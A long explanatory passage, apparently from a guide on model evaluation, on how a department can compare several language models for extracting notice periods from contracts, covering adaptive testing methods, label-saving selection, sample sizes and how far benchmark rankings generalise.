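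Khair and Komiyama also use the fact that the best model is unlikely to come last among many. Their schedule drops models sooner at first than the original does and saves more of the budget for the last few. With four models and 190 answers, it drops the first model after 16 contracts and the second after 27, and the two finalists answer 72 each. They compare methods by how fast the chance of a wrong choice shrinks as the budget grows, in the worst case for problems of a given difficulty. The original schedule achieves about a quarter of the best possible rate when there are many models, while theirs achieves at least 11/12 of it for any number of models. Both fractions assume that scores follow bell curves with equal spread and that models' scores are independent.

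Dropping models sooner can also give worse results, as it did in one case in Khair and Komiyama's experiments. *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (2023) proves that for some sets of three options, given enough tests, dividing them equally makes fewer mistakes than successive rejects.

### Model calls or human labels?

In the example, the department saves 50 model calls, meaning requests to run a model on an item, but no human labeling. A and B both answer all 60 contracts, so an employee still has to find the correct notice period in each one, and those same answers could have been used to score C and D.

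Model calls can cost more than the employee's time when an item is a long task, but probably not when it is a short question about a contract. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites costs of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and about $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine agent benchmarks.

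If a person has to judge every answer, as with translations or summaries, dropping a model also saves human work. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, using data from a large translation competition. One of their methods tests all the models on a few items, then repeatedly picks the next model to test at random, with probability proportional to one divided by its current rank. With four models, the leader gets 48% of the further judgements, and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. In their simulations, this kind of allocation ranked the top models more accurately than equal testing. But it keeps testing a leader that is already far ahead, so they also propose testing whichever model would most increase confidence in the ranking, with the most weight on the top places.

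### Methods that save model calls

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, applied bandit methods to the choice of models and prompts. Their first method, UCB-E, gives each candidate an optimistic score:

Optimistic score = average so far + √(a / items answered)

The candidate with the highest optimistic score gets the next item, drawn at random from those it hasn't answered. The constant a controls how much the method favours candidates with few results, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 1. A model with 6 right out of 10 then has an average of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.32, for an optimistic score of 0.92, while one with 75 right out of 100 has 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85. The first model gets the next item because it could still turn out to be better. Its bonus shrinks as it answers more items, and if its average stays low, the method stops choosing it.

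Their second method, UCB-E-LRF, also predicts the scores it hasn't measured. It gives each candidate and each item a number so that their products match the known scores as closely as possible, then uses those products to fill in the missing scores. It does this 64 times, each time leaving out some of the known scores. It then tests the chosen candidate on the item where the 64 predictions differ most, because that prediction is the least certain.

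Zhou and colleagues tried both methods on six sets of results, each with 103 to 205 candidates and 784 to 1,546 items. The methods typically found a top candidate with 5% to 15% of the model calls needed for a full test. On one version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, they needed 8%, compared with 80% to 90% for methods that chose candidates at random or tested all of them equally. These results counted near ties as correct, such as a choice whose full score was within one percentage point of the best.

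UCB-E draws items separately for each candidate, so two models can end up with different questions, and the comparison loses the benefit of pairing. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with Synchronized Successive Rejects, which gives all remaining models the same questions and compares them question by question. The four-model example already worked this way. If A and B had been tested on separate sets of 60 contracts, A's chance of beating B would have been about 90% instead of 96%.

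Lyu and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee improves as models become more alike in which questions they get right. The method has no settings to tune, whereas UCB-E needs a value for the parameter a. Across 15 standard benchmarks, it had the lowest average error rate of the methods they compared and, in the worst case, needed the smallest budget to find the best model reliably. In its summary for general readers, *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* reports savings of up to a factor of three.

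PULSE, the method that Tolochinsky and colleagues propose, returns to predicted scores but corrects their errors. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and a model has got 16 of its first 20 right. A prediction formula expects it to get 60 of the other 80 right. The method now draws ten of those 80 at random. The formula expected 8.5 right answers on these ten, but the model gets 8. Scaling the shortfall of 0.5 up from ten items to 80 gives a correction of −4, so the estimate is:

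(16 + 60 − 4) / 100 = 72%

The predictions show that the ten items were easier than most. Without them, the estimate would be (16 + 8 × 8) / 100 = 80%. As with prediction-powered inference, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the formula is poor. PULSE averages such estimates over successive draws and gives the predictions less weight when they seem unhelpful. With the best weight, a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual scores reduces the variance by about a third.

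Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on published results for 4,400 models. They used the older half to learn about the questions and searched for the best model in the newer half. To find it 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse than PULSE and UCB-E at every budget on both sets of benchmarks. This is good evidence for the correction, but the tests allowed up to 540,800 calls and relied on complete results from thousands of older models, neither of which the department has.

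These methods all treat every call as equally expensive and require the tester to set a budget in advance. GittinsEval, the method in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026), takes prices into account. For each model, it calculates how good the best alternative would have to be to make further testing of that model not worth the cost. This figure is higher for models that look promising, have uncertain scores or are cheap to run. The model with the highest figure gets the next batch of items, and testing can stop when that model has already answered every item. If the tester wants a recommendation sooner, the method subtracts one standard deviation from each model's estimated score, so that a model doesn't win because of a few lucky answers.

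GittinsEval often found a model almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of a full test, and its stopping rule usually ended testing at 1% to 10%. But Xie and colleagues chose the setting that trades cost against quality partly from experiments on the same benchmarks, and the version that did best also used average scores from those benchmarks to set its starting assumptions. A new user would have to guess both. *Knowing When to Stop*, by Pilditch, describes a related tool from the UK AI Security Institute that applies a stopping rule to repeated testing of the same items. It keeps sampling only where the estimates are still uncertain.

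### Methods that save human labels

If instead model calls are cheap and the employee's time is scarce, the department can run every model on hundreds of unmarked contracts and look at the answers before deciding which contracts to mark.

Proving a 10-point gap between models A and B takes about 150 contracts if exactly one of them is right on 20% of contracts. If the department draws 150 contracts at random and runs both models on them, the employee only has to mark those on which the models gave different notice periods. That will be about 30 contracts, plus any on which both models were wrong in different ways. Skipping the rest doesn't change the measured gap, because when the models give the same answer they are either both right or both wrong.

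With more than two models, some disagreements are more useful than others. If A and B are the likely winners, a contract that separates C from D is hardly worth marking. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, turn this into a rule called SELECT-LLM. It gives each model a probability of being the best, starting with equal probabilities, and repeats three steps:

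1. For each unmarked item q, calculate the expected similarity of two answers when both models are drawn at random according to these probabilities: Σ P(j) × P(k) × similarity of j's and k's answers to q, summed over all pairs j and k. Choose the item with the lowest total.
2. Have a person write the correct answer.
3. Multiply each model's probability by exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity of its answer to the correct one and τ controls how strongly one label counts. Then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

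Suppose three models, A, B and C, each start with a probability of 1/3, and similarity is 1 for identical notice periods and 0 otherwise. A contract on which all three agree has a total of 1, one on which only C differs has 5/9, and one on which all three differ has 1/3. The employee marks a contract on which all three differ and finds that A was right. With τ = 1, A's probability rises to 58% and the others fall to 21% each. A contract that separates A from B and C now has a total of 0.51, while one that separates C from A and B has 0.67. The rule picks the contract with the lower total, which tests A against both other models.

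However many items the employee has marked, the model with the highest probability is also the one with the highest total score on those items. The probabilities therefore affect which items the employee marks, but not how the marks determine the final choice. The similarity measure can also compare longer texts, so the rule works for summaries and translations if someone can write a reference answer.

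SELECT-LLM is the third in a series of methods from overlapping groups of researchers. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2025) introduced the first, MODEL SELECTOR, in *All models are wrong, some are useful*. They built it for classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories, and left models that generate text to future work. MODEL SELECTOR needs only the predicted categories and a single parameter for how far the candidates' predictions differ from the true labels.

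The second, LLM SELECTOR, comes from *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025). A judge compares each model's answer with that of one baseline model, without a reference answer, and records a win, a draw or a loss. Before choosing an item, the method predicts these results using ten crude judges, which rate an answer higher if its word sequences are common among all the candidates' answers. It then picks the item expected to leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.

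The 2026 method has the same five authors and the same aim as LLM SELECTOR, but it replaces the crude judges with direct comparisons between the models' answers. Its labels are reference answers, so one piece of human work scores every model, whereas labelling one item for LLM SELECTOR can require dozens of comparisons (one benchmark had 68 models). The newer method doesn't cover preference judgements, so LLM SELECTOR is still relevant when no single reference answer exists.

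| Method | One label | Tested on | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL SELECTOR | the correct category | 16 datasets, over 1,500 classifiers | up to 94% |
| LLM SELECTOR | every model's answer compared with a baseline's | 6 benchmarks, 151 models | 58%, 50% and 40% on three, about none on the others |
| SELECT-LLM | a reference answer | 23 datasets, 156 models | 15% to 82% |

The savings are relative to the best competing method on each dataset. For the two language model methods, they are savings in the labels needed to find the best model in every simulated run, and 30 labels will be far too few for that. With few labels, SELECT-LLM's advantage is less certain. On six of the 23 datasets, a simpler rule was ahead at first, for up to 16% of the pool (80 labels in a pool of 500). That rule picks for labeling the items on which the models agree least, without using the labels collected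 so far. It was also the strongest competitor on 17 datasets, so a tester could reasonably start with it.

SELECT-LLM can also choose badly when labels are few. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With enough labels to find the best model in 70% of runs, the worst 5% of its choices scored at least 14.4% below that model. The corresponding gap was only 2.4% when the same number of items was chosen at random. SELECT-LLM's gap fell to 2.2% once it had enough labels to find the best model in 80% of runs. Across all datasets and stages, it had the smallest gap in 64 of 92 comparisons.

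### When the top models are close

No method can drop a model that might still be the best. Researchers often summarize the difficulty of a choice with this number, where each gap is the difference in accuracy between the best model and one rival:

H₁ = Σ 1 / gap²

If A leads its three rivals by 10, 20 and 30 points, H₁ is 100 + 25 + 11 = 136. If B is only 2 points behind, the first term becomes 2,500 and the other two hardly matter. Zhou and colleagues' six sets of results show how much this number can vary:

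| Candidates | Number | Items | H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on AlpacaEval | 154 | 805 | 966 |
| The same without GPT-4 Turbo, the clear winner | 153 | 805 | 4,462 |
| Models and settings on PIQA (everyday physics) | 103 | 1,000 | 10,273 |
| Models and settings on GSM8K | 122 | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| Prompts on PIQA | 177 | 1,546 | 66,284 |
| Prompts on GSM8K | 205 | 784 | 107,445 |

Finding a top candidate took just under 5% of the full test's model calls on the easiest set and more than 20% on the hardest. Prompts for a single model were harder to separate than different models because their scores were more alike. UCB-E was slightly better on the easy sets, while predicting the missing scores saved about 10% of the full test's calls on the hard ones.

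Dropping C and D early doesn't make A and B easier to tell apart. If A is 2 points better than B and they disagree on 20% of contracts, A will score higher than B on a 60-contract test only about 64% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 1,350 contracts. A bandit method can avoid running C and D on those 1,350 contracts, but it still has to run A and B on them. If all four models are within 2 points of each other, successive rejects will drop them almost at random. The department then loses little by choosing wrongly, and it would do better to compare prices than to mark hundreds more contracts.

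### The winner's score and the pool it came from

When a test concentrates on informative items, the scores on those items don't measure overall accuracy. On the contracts where A and B disagree, A is right 75% of the time and B 25%, although their true accuracies are 80% and 70%. Reporting scores from only those contracts would make both models look worse than they are and the gap between them look five times as large. The department can recover the true gap by dividing the difference in wins by the number of contracts in the original random sample, including the unmarked ones. To find out whether A makes fewer than one error in twenty, it also has to mark some contracts on which the models agree, because they can agree on a wrong answer.

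Stopping a model's test early can distort its score even when the items are a random sample. A model that starts badly is dropped before later items can raise its score, so the scores of rejected models tend to be too low. The winner's score tends to be too high, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* shows that reporting such scores can change conclusions about which system to use.

The order of the items can also distort the comparison. If every model starts with the hardest contracts, a model dropped early has been tested only on hard ones, so its average is misleadingly low. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by treating each score as the sum of a model's quality, an item's difficulty and random noise. They estimate quality and difficulty from the available scores, predict the missing scores and compare all models on the same full set of items. A tester who puts the contracts in random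 order and gives all remaining models the same ones doesn't need this correction to compare those models.

All these experiments also define the best model as the one with the highest score on a fixed set of items. For SELECT-LLM, that set is a sample of 200 to 1,000 queries, and the method succeeds if it finds the model that would score highest if all of them were labelled. This is the right target if the department wants to process a particular archive, since the chosen model will answer the remaining contracts in the same pool. It is less suitable for choosing a model for next year's contracts, even if they are of exactly the same kind. If A is truly 3 points better than B and they disagree on 20% of contracts, A will score higher on a fully marked pool of 200 only about 83% of the time. In this case, a method that always finds the highest-scoring model in the pool will still pick the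 wrong model for future contracts about one time in six.

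## Does the winner on one small test win on other tasks?

A test on a million supplier contracts would have almost no sampling error. It would show whether model A or model B is better at finding notice periods in such contracts, but not which one writes better summaries of disputes.

Suppose the department wants to know A's average lead over B across all kinds of office work, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of τ. If it draws T tasks at random and marks n items for each, with a disagreement rate of r, then approximately:

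Standard error of the average lead = √[(τ² + r/n) / T]

Adding items from a single task shrinks only r/n, so the standard error can't fall below τ. If τ is 10 points and r is 20%, a million items from one task give a standard error of 10 points, while five items from each of ten tasks give 7.1 points. Those fifty items are better evidence for a claim about office work in general than a million items about notice periods.

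### Short contracts and long ones

The same problem can arise within what looks like a single task. Suppose A gets 95% of short contracts right but only 65% of long ones, while B gets 88% and 83%. The better model then depends on the mix:

| Share of long contracts | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.0% | 87.5% | A by 4.5 points |
| 28% | 86.6% | 86.6% | neither |
| 50% | 80.0% | 85.5% | B by 5.5 points |

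If half of the contracts in the archive are long but the employee mostly picks ones that take five minutes to read, the pilot will favour A. Marking more contracts picked the same way will only make the department more confident in the wrong model.

The department can correct for the mix by scoring the two groups separately and weighting each by its share of the archive. That gives 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 18 = −5.5, which puts B ahead by 5.5 points. But a 30-contract pilot with 10% long contracts has only three long ones, and A's accuracy on three contracts has a standard error of about 28 points. If the pilot had no long contracts, the department couldn't make this correction.

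*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows with real models that the winner can depend on a test's mix of questions. In 100 simulations, the researchers built tests of 1,000 questions by choosing them at random, balancing them by subject, or copying the mix of topics in one of two well-known evaluations. The overall ranking of the models stayed roughly the same, but changing the mix reversed the order of some pairs and changed which model a buyer would select.

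### How hand-picked items mislead

People rarely draw test items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks. Of these, 12.3% used only items that were readily available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such items. The paper gives the AIME mathematics exam as an example of the risk. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems contain numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

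People also choose test items partly because they are easy to grade. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 40.7% scored answers only by exact match with a reference answer. An employee who wants a quick pilot will similarly skip a contract whose notice period depends on two conflicting clauses, although the models may differ most on such contracts.

A file of known failures is even more misleading. Suppose the department already uses B, which is 80% accurate, and has saved the contracts that B got wrong. A is 70% accurate, and the two models disagree on 20% of all contracts, with only A right on 5% and only B right on 15%. A therefore gets a quarter of B's failures right. On the saved file A scores 25% and B scores zero (if it repeats its answers), although A is 10 points worse overall. The file can show whether a new model fixes an old problem, but almost any new model will beat B on it.

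Finally, a model may have seen the test items during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores partly reflect memorized questions, answer options and online discussion of them. The department's unpublished contracts are better test items in this respect, because a model is less likely to have seen them than contracts from a public set such as CUAD.

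Practice with a type of question can help a model even if it has never seen the exact test questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed when the researchers tested the unmodified models, but became much more alike after they adapted every model to the task. So the winner sometimes changes between related tests because the models have had unequal practice. The reason matters less to a buyer who will use the model without adapting it, since unequal practice will also affect how well it does the buyer's work.

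### Seven winners in nine tests of persuasion

Even tests meant to measure the same ability can produce different winners. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for donations. Seven of the fifteen models came first on at least one test.

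The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings. The average correlation among the eight tests that gave stable results was 0.25. If the scores follow bell curves, two tests with that correlation would rank a random pair of models in the same order only about 58% of the time.

Too few items can't explain the weak correlation between tests. When the researchers split each of these eight tests into random halves, the models ranked in much the same order on both halves. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation between tests only to 0.29. Most of the agreement between tests came from small models that did badly on nearly everything. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00, though five models are too few for a precise figure.

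Some models refused some of the tasks and scored zero on them, which explains part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom refused outright, but when asked to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Leaving out direct refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34, so most of the disagreement remained.

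### Does the test measure what the buyer needs?

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) says that users care whether a system can do mathematics rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

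Two common checks compare a test with other tests. Convergent validity requires it to agree with tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity requires it to agree less with tests of different abilities. Researchers often expect a correlation of at least 0.7 between two measures of the same thing, but most correlations between the persuasion tests were far lower. One persuasion test, which measured how far a model could shift opinions on subjective claims, also did badly on discriminant validity. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with general capability, higher than with any other persuasion test.

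Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Arawjo appears to cite this same survey. The percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately well, but their disagreement can't explain why so few articles used statistics.

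The most demanding check is whether a good score predicts the result people ultimately want. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on several aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers, then with the pupils' learning gains, measured as progress over the year beyond what their earlier results and circumstances predicted.

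Models that agreed more closely with the expert observers agreed no better with the learning gains, and often agreed worse. A school that picked the model closest to the observers could therefore have ended up with a worse guide to learning. Choosing a different model or prompt wouldn't have helped much, since those choices reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. Most of the error was common to all the models, and combining their ratings made it worse. A weak relationship is partly to be expected, because learning gains are a noisy measure and the models only read transcripts while the observers watched videos, but that doesn't explain why closer agreement with the observers so often went with worse agreement with the learning gains.

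### How often does the winner change?

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) made the largest of these comparisons in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collecting more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, but another model beat it in 36 languages. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of those, so many of the other 28 differences could be due to chance.

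When the researchers translated the questions into English, the overall winner, GPT-5.5, lost first place in 63 of the 91 sets. Its average was only 0.1 points above Gemini's, though, and models this close will often swap places. For both the original and translated questions, the full rankings for individual languages correlated strongly with the overall ranking.

Near ties may also explain part of a larger change in rankings. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) placed five models on ideological scales in English, Spanish and French. Between 40% and 50% of the pairs of models changed order from English to another language, about as many as random ordering would produce. The researchers warn that some models' scores were so close that their order could change from run to run.

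In programming, the leaders were more stable. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested how well models add logging statements, which record what a program is doing, in six programming languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.91, and the order changed only below second place. A buyer who could afford either leader could have relied on a test in one language, but a buyer limited to cheaper models might have chosen a different model depending on the language tested.

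Tasks within one job can have different winners too. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), a different model did best on each of four editing tasks. But the figure-checking task contained only five defects and another task used a single manuscript, so some of those models may have won by chance. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) also reports different winners for different kinds of change to a patient's case. Grok 4.20 led clearly on the 269 cases where an earlier treatment had failed, scoring 0.87 to the runner-up's 0.79. Claude Opus 4.7 led on the 129 cases where a test result changed, but only by 0.52 to 0.50, which could easily be chance.

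The limit a tester sets on answer length can also affect which model leads. On a set of mathematics problems in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B led clearly at limits from 256 to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At a limit of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led, though not significantly.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that a method's reputation depends partly on which benchmarks its field adopts. They took every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a successor to GLUE, and ranked about 55 models by their average score on each set. Across the 70 sets, there were six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. Many of the models were variations on the same basic design, so their scores were probably close enough that changing the tasks easily changed their order.

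### Why general rankings are still useful

Still, models that do well on one public benchmark mostly do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. By the bell-curve calculation, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time.

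*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in its score on one of these four. Using three measures of ability instead of one average raised this only to 81%.

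Even when the winner changes between tasks, using one model for all of them also often scores nearly as well as picking the best model for each. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), no model scored highest on all fourteen benchmarks, but the best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each.

These correlations are less helpful for choosing from a shortlist. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a task-specific strength, and both benchmarks have the same spread of each. The correlation between them is then:

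Correlation = general variance / (general variance + task-specific variance)

If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and task-specific strengths have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between scores on two benchmarks is 100/125, or 0.80. On a shortlist of recent models whose general abilities have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to 9/34, or 0.26. In a random pair from the shortlist, the model that scores higher on the first benchmark also scores higher on the second about 59% of the time, compared with 80% for a random pair from all models.

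Researchers also disagree about why benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. One underlying ability might make a model better at everything, or developers might be working on each skill that customers want, so that separate skills improve at the same time. In the second case, a high average score would be a poor guide to performance on a task that no developer has worked on.

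The benchmark data fit both explanations. A single dimension captures about half of the variation in scores. A second dimension, barely distinguishable from noise, separates models that are good at working with software but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. The first group is mostly versions of Claude. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents. Kearns adds that the general factor in an older leaderboard mostly reflected model size, which would make it less useful for comparing models of similar size.

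### When should public scores outweigh five contracts?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, measured how accurately scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model and each benchmark with a few numbers and combines these to predict the hidden scores. Its median error was 4.6 points. It put 84% of pairs of models in the right order, and 92% of those whose scores were at least 5 points apart.

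Like Anchor Points, BenchPress needs many models' results on the test it predicts, so the department can't use it for its own contracts. But its prediction errors give a rough idea of how much to trust a public ranking on a new task. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median absolute error of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7. If the errors for two models are also independent, the error in the predicted gap between them has a standard deviation of about 10 points.

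Let τ now stand for that uncertainty. The shrinkage formula used earlier for the winner's score also shows how to combine the predicted gap with the one measured locally, which has a variance of about r/n:

Weight on the local test = τ² / (τ² + r/n)

At 20% disagreement, the weights are:

| Uncertainty in the predicted gap (τ) | 5 items | 30 items | 100 items | Items for equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
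| 5 points | 6% | 27% | 56% | 80 |
| 10 points | 20% | 60% | 83% | 20 |
| 20 points | 50% | 86% | 95% | 5 |

Suppose public scores predict that A will be 8 points better, but on five contracts B wins one and A wins none, so B leads by 20 points. With τ at 10 points, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20, which still puts A ahead by 2.4 points. If B had the same 20-point lead on 30 contracts, the estimate would put B ahead by 8.8 points, and the department should choose B.

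Public scores should therefore usually outweigh results on five contracts when several benchmarks resemble the task and the gap between the models is large. They should count for less when the task is unusual, when models might refuse it, or when the published scores are close. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running the same benchmark with different software can change a score by more than 5 points, and that many published scores come from the models' own makers.

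Five contracts can still reveal a serious problem. If A can't read the department's scanned files, it may fail all five. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would fail all five only about once in 3,000 such tests, so the department can reject A whatever its benchmark scores.

### How long does a result last?

A test result applies to the version of the model tested, and the maker may later replace that version, sometimes under the same product name. Dementaviciute and colleagues guarded against this by using dated versions of the two models that acted as judge and simulated listener. The department can do the same where a provider offers dated versions, and should at least record the model version and date for every test.

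Scores from older models are also a worse guide to new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their models by release date and predicted scores for the newest third, given three known scores for each model. The predictions were worse when the method learned from the oldest third than from the middle third.

The marked contracts stay useful longer than the scores, because a contract's notice period doesn't change when a new model comes out. If the department keeps the contracts, the correct answers and each model's results, it can run a new version on the same contracts and make a paired comparison with the old one. Even 30 contracts that the old version handled correctly can be enough to reveal a serious decline. If the new version fails on one in ten such contracts, the test will show at least one failure 96% of the time.

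The test items may eventually become too easy. Dehghani and colleagues describe how researchers compete over tiny gains on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, until somebody publishes a harder version. Similarly, the department's test can no longer rank the candidates once they all get all 30 contracts right.

If the department expects to replace the model after a quarter of the contracts it had planned for, it should mark about half as many for the test, according to the square-root rule for the best test size. A larger set is justified if the department can reuse the marked contracts for its next choice, because the same marking work then serves several decisions.

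## What does a sound comparison of several models require?

Suppose the department now has four candidates, A to D, and wants a comparison that other buyers could rely on. Most of the design work happens before anyone runs a model.

### Decisions to make before the test

The department should start by writing down the decision, including the models, the task and the population. For example, it may need to decide which of four models will read notice periods in next year's supplier contracts. Those contracts don't exist yet, so the department has to sample from this year's and argue that the two sets are similar.

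The next step is to decide the smallest gap between models that matters, which depends on how much time errors and switching models take. Suppose the department processes 10,000 contracts a year and each wrong notice period takes 20 minutes to correct. A 5-point gap then adds about 170 hours of corrections a year. If switching models would also take about 170 hours, a smaller gap isn't worth acting on in the first year.

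The department then draws contracts at random from each stratum (a group such as short contracts, long contracts or poor scans), in proportion to the stratum's size. The strata should be based on features that somebody can check, because people are poor at guessing what is difficult for models. *New Report*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes an analysis of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models.

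All the models need the same marking rules, but they may not need the same prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, requires identical scoring but lets testers adapt prompts when they want to measure each model's best performance. A prompt written for B may lower A's score. If the department tunes its prompts, it should give every model the same number of attempts and avoid tuning on the contracts reserved for the final test.

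The models should also run with the same surrounding software. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the software's effects on scores cancel out when models run under the same conditions. This is true only to the extent that the software suits the models equally well.

Finally, the department should record the model versions, prompts, marking rules, number of contracts and planned decision before it sees any results. Researchers call this preregistration. The International Network describes a strict form, in which evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start working with the model. One dated page would be enough for the department.

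### Four models and 960 contracts

Four models make six pairs. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/6 for each, which raises the usual 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 2.64. For a 5-point gap and a 20% disagreement rate:

n = (2.64 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 960

Comparing a single pair would require 620 examples. The 80% power applies to each pair separately, so if A leads the other three models by exactly 5 points each, the chance of detecting all three leads is between 51% and 80%.

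Many decisions need fewer contracts. A department that only wants to pick the best of four can use Bechhofer's method, which uses 2.06 in place of the 1.645 for two models. If it already uses B and only wants to know whether a challenger differs from it, three comparisons are enough. The last three rows of the table are for a two-round version, described below.

| Aim | Contracts | Model answers |
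|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of four with 95% probability if it leads by at least 5 points | 335 | 1,340 |
| Compare one pair | 620 | 1,240 |
| Compare three challengers with the current model | 830 | 3,320 |
| Compare all six pairs | 960 | 3,840 |
| Two rounds, two models survive the first | 720 | 1,640 |
| Two rounds, three survive | 930 | 2,890 |
| Two rounds, all four survive | 1,060 | 4,240 |

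All four models should answer every contract, but as with two models, the employee only has to mark the contracts on which their answers differ. A pair of models disagrees when one is right and the other is wrong. If one or three models are right on a contract, three of the six pairs disagree, and if two are right, four pairs disagree. If each pair disagrees on 20% of contracts, the average contract has 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 disagreeing pairs, so some models must be right and others wrong on between 30% and 40% of contracts. That comes to 290 to 385 contracts to mark, plus any on which all four are wrong but their answers differ.

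Repeated runs can reduce the number of contracts further. If half the variance of the gap is run-to-run noise, running each model three times cuts the requirement from 960 contracts to about 640 but doubles the number of answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the task. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more between attempts at the same question on the logical fallacies task, and more between questions on the simple tables task, so reruns would help more with the fallacies and new questions more with the tables. Where people rate the answers, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) offers a method for choosing both the number of items and the number of ratings per item.

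Suppose A gets 86% of the 960 contracts right, B 84%, C 79% and D 74%. After the correction, a gap has to be at least 3.8 points to be significant. The department can report three tiers, with A and B in the top one, and buy the cheaper of the two. It shouldn't report that A and B are equally good, because A's lead could be almost 6 points. If C had scored 81.5%, it would have differed significantly from A but not from B, and a list of the pairs that differ significantly would be clearer than tiers.

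With so many contracts, picking the highest of four scores inflates the winner's score by about one point at most. It is therefore worth marking the winner on a held-out set of contracts only if the department has to show that the model meets a strict standard.

### Two rounds instead of one

The department can do less testing by concentrating on the models that could still win. In the first round, it tests all four models on 100 contracts and drops any that trail the leader by 10 points or more. When pairs of models disagree on 20% of the contracts, this rule has at most about a 5% chance of dropping the best model and at least a 90% chance of dropping a model that is 15 points worse than the best.

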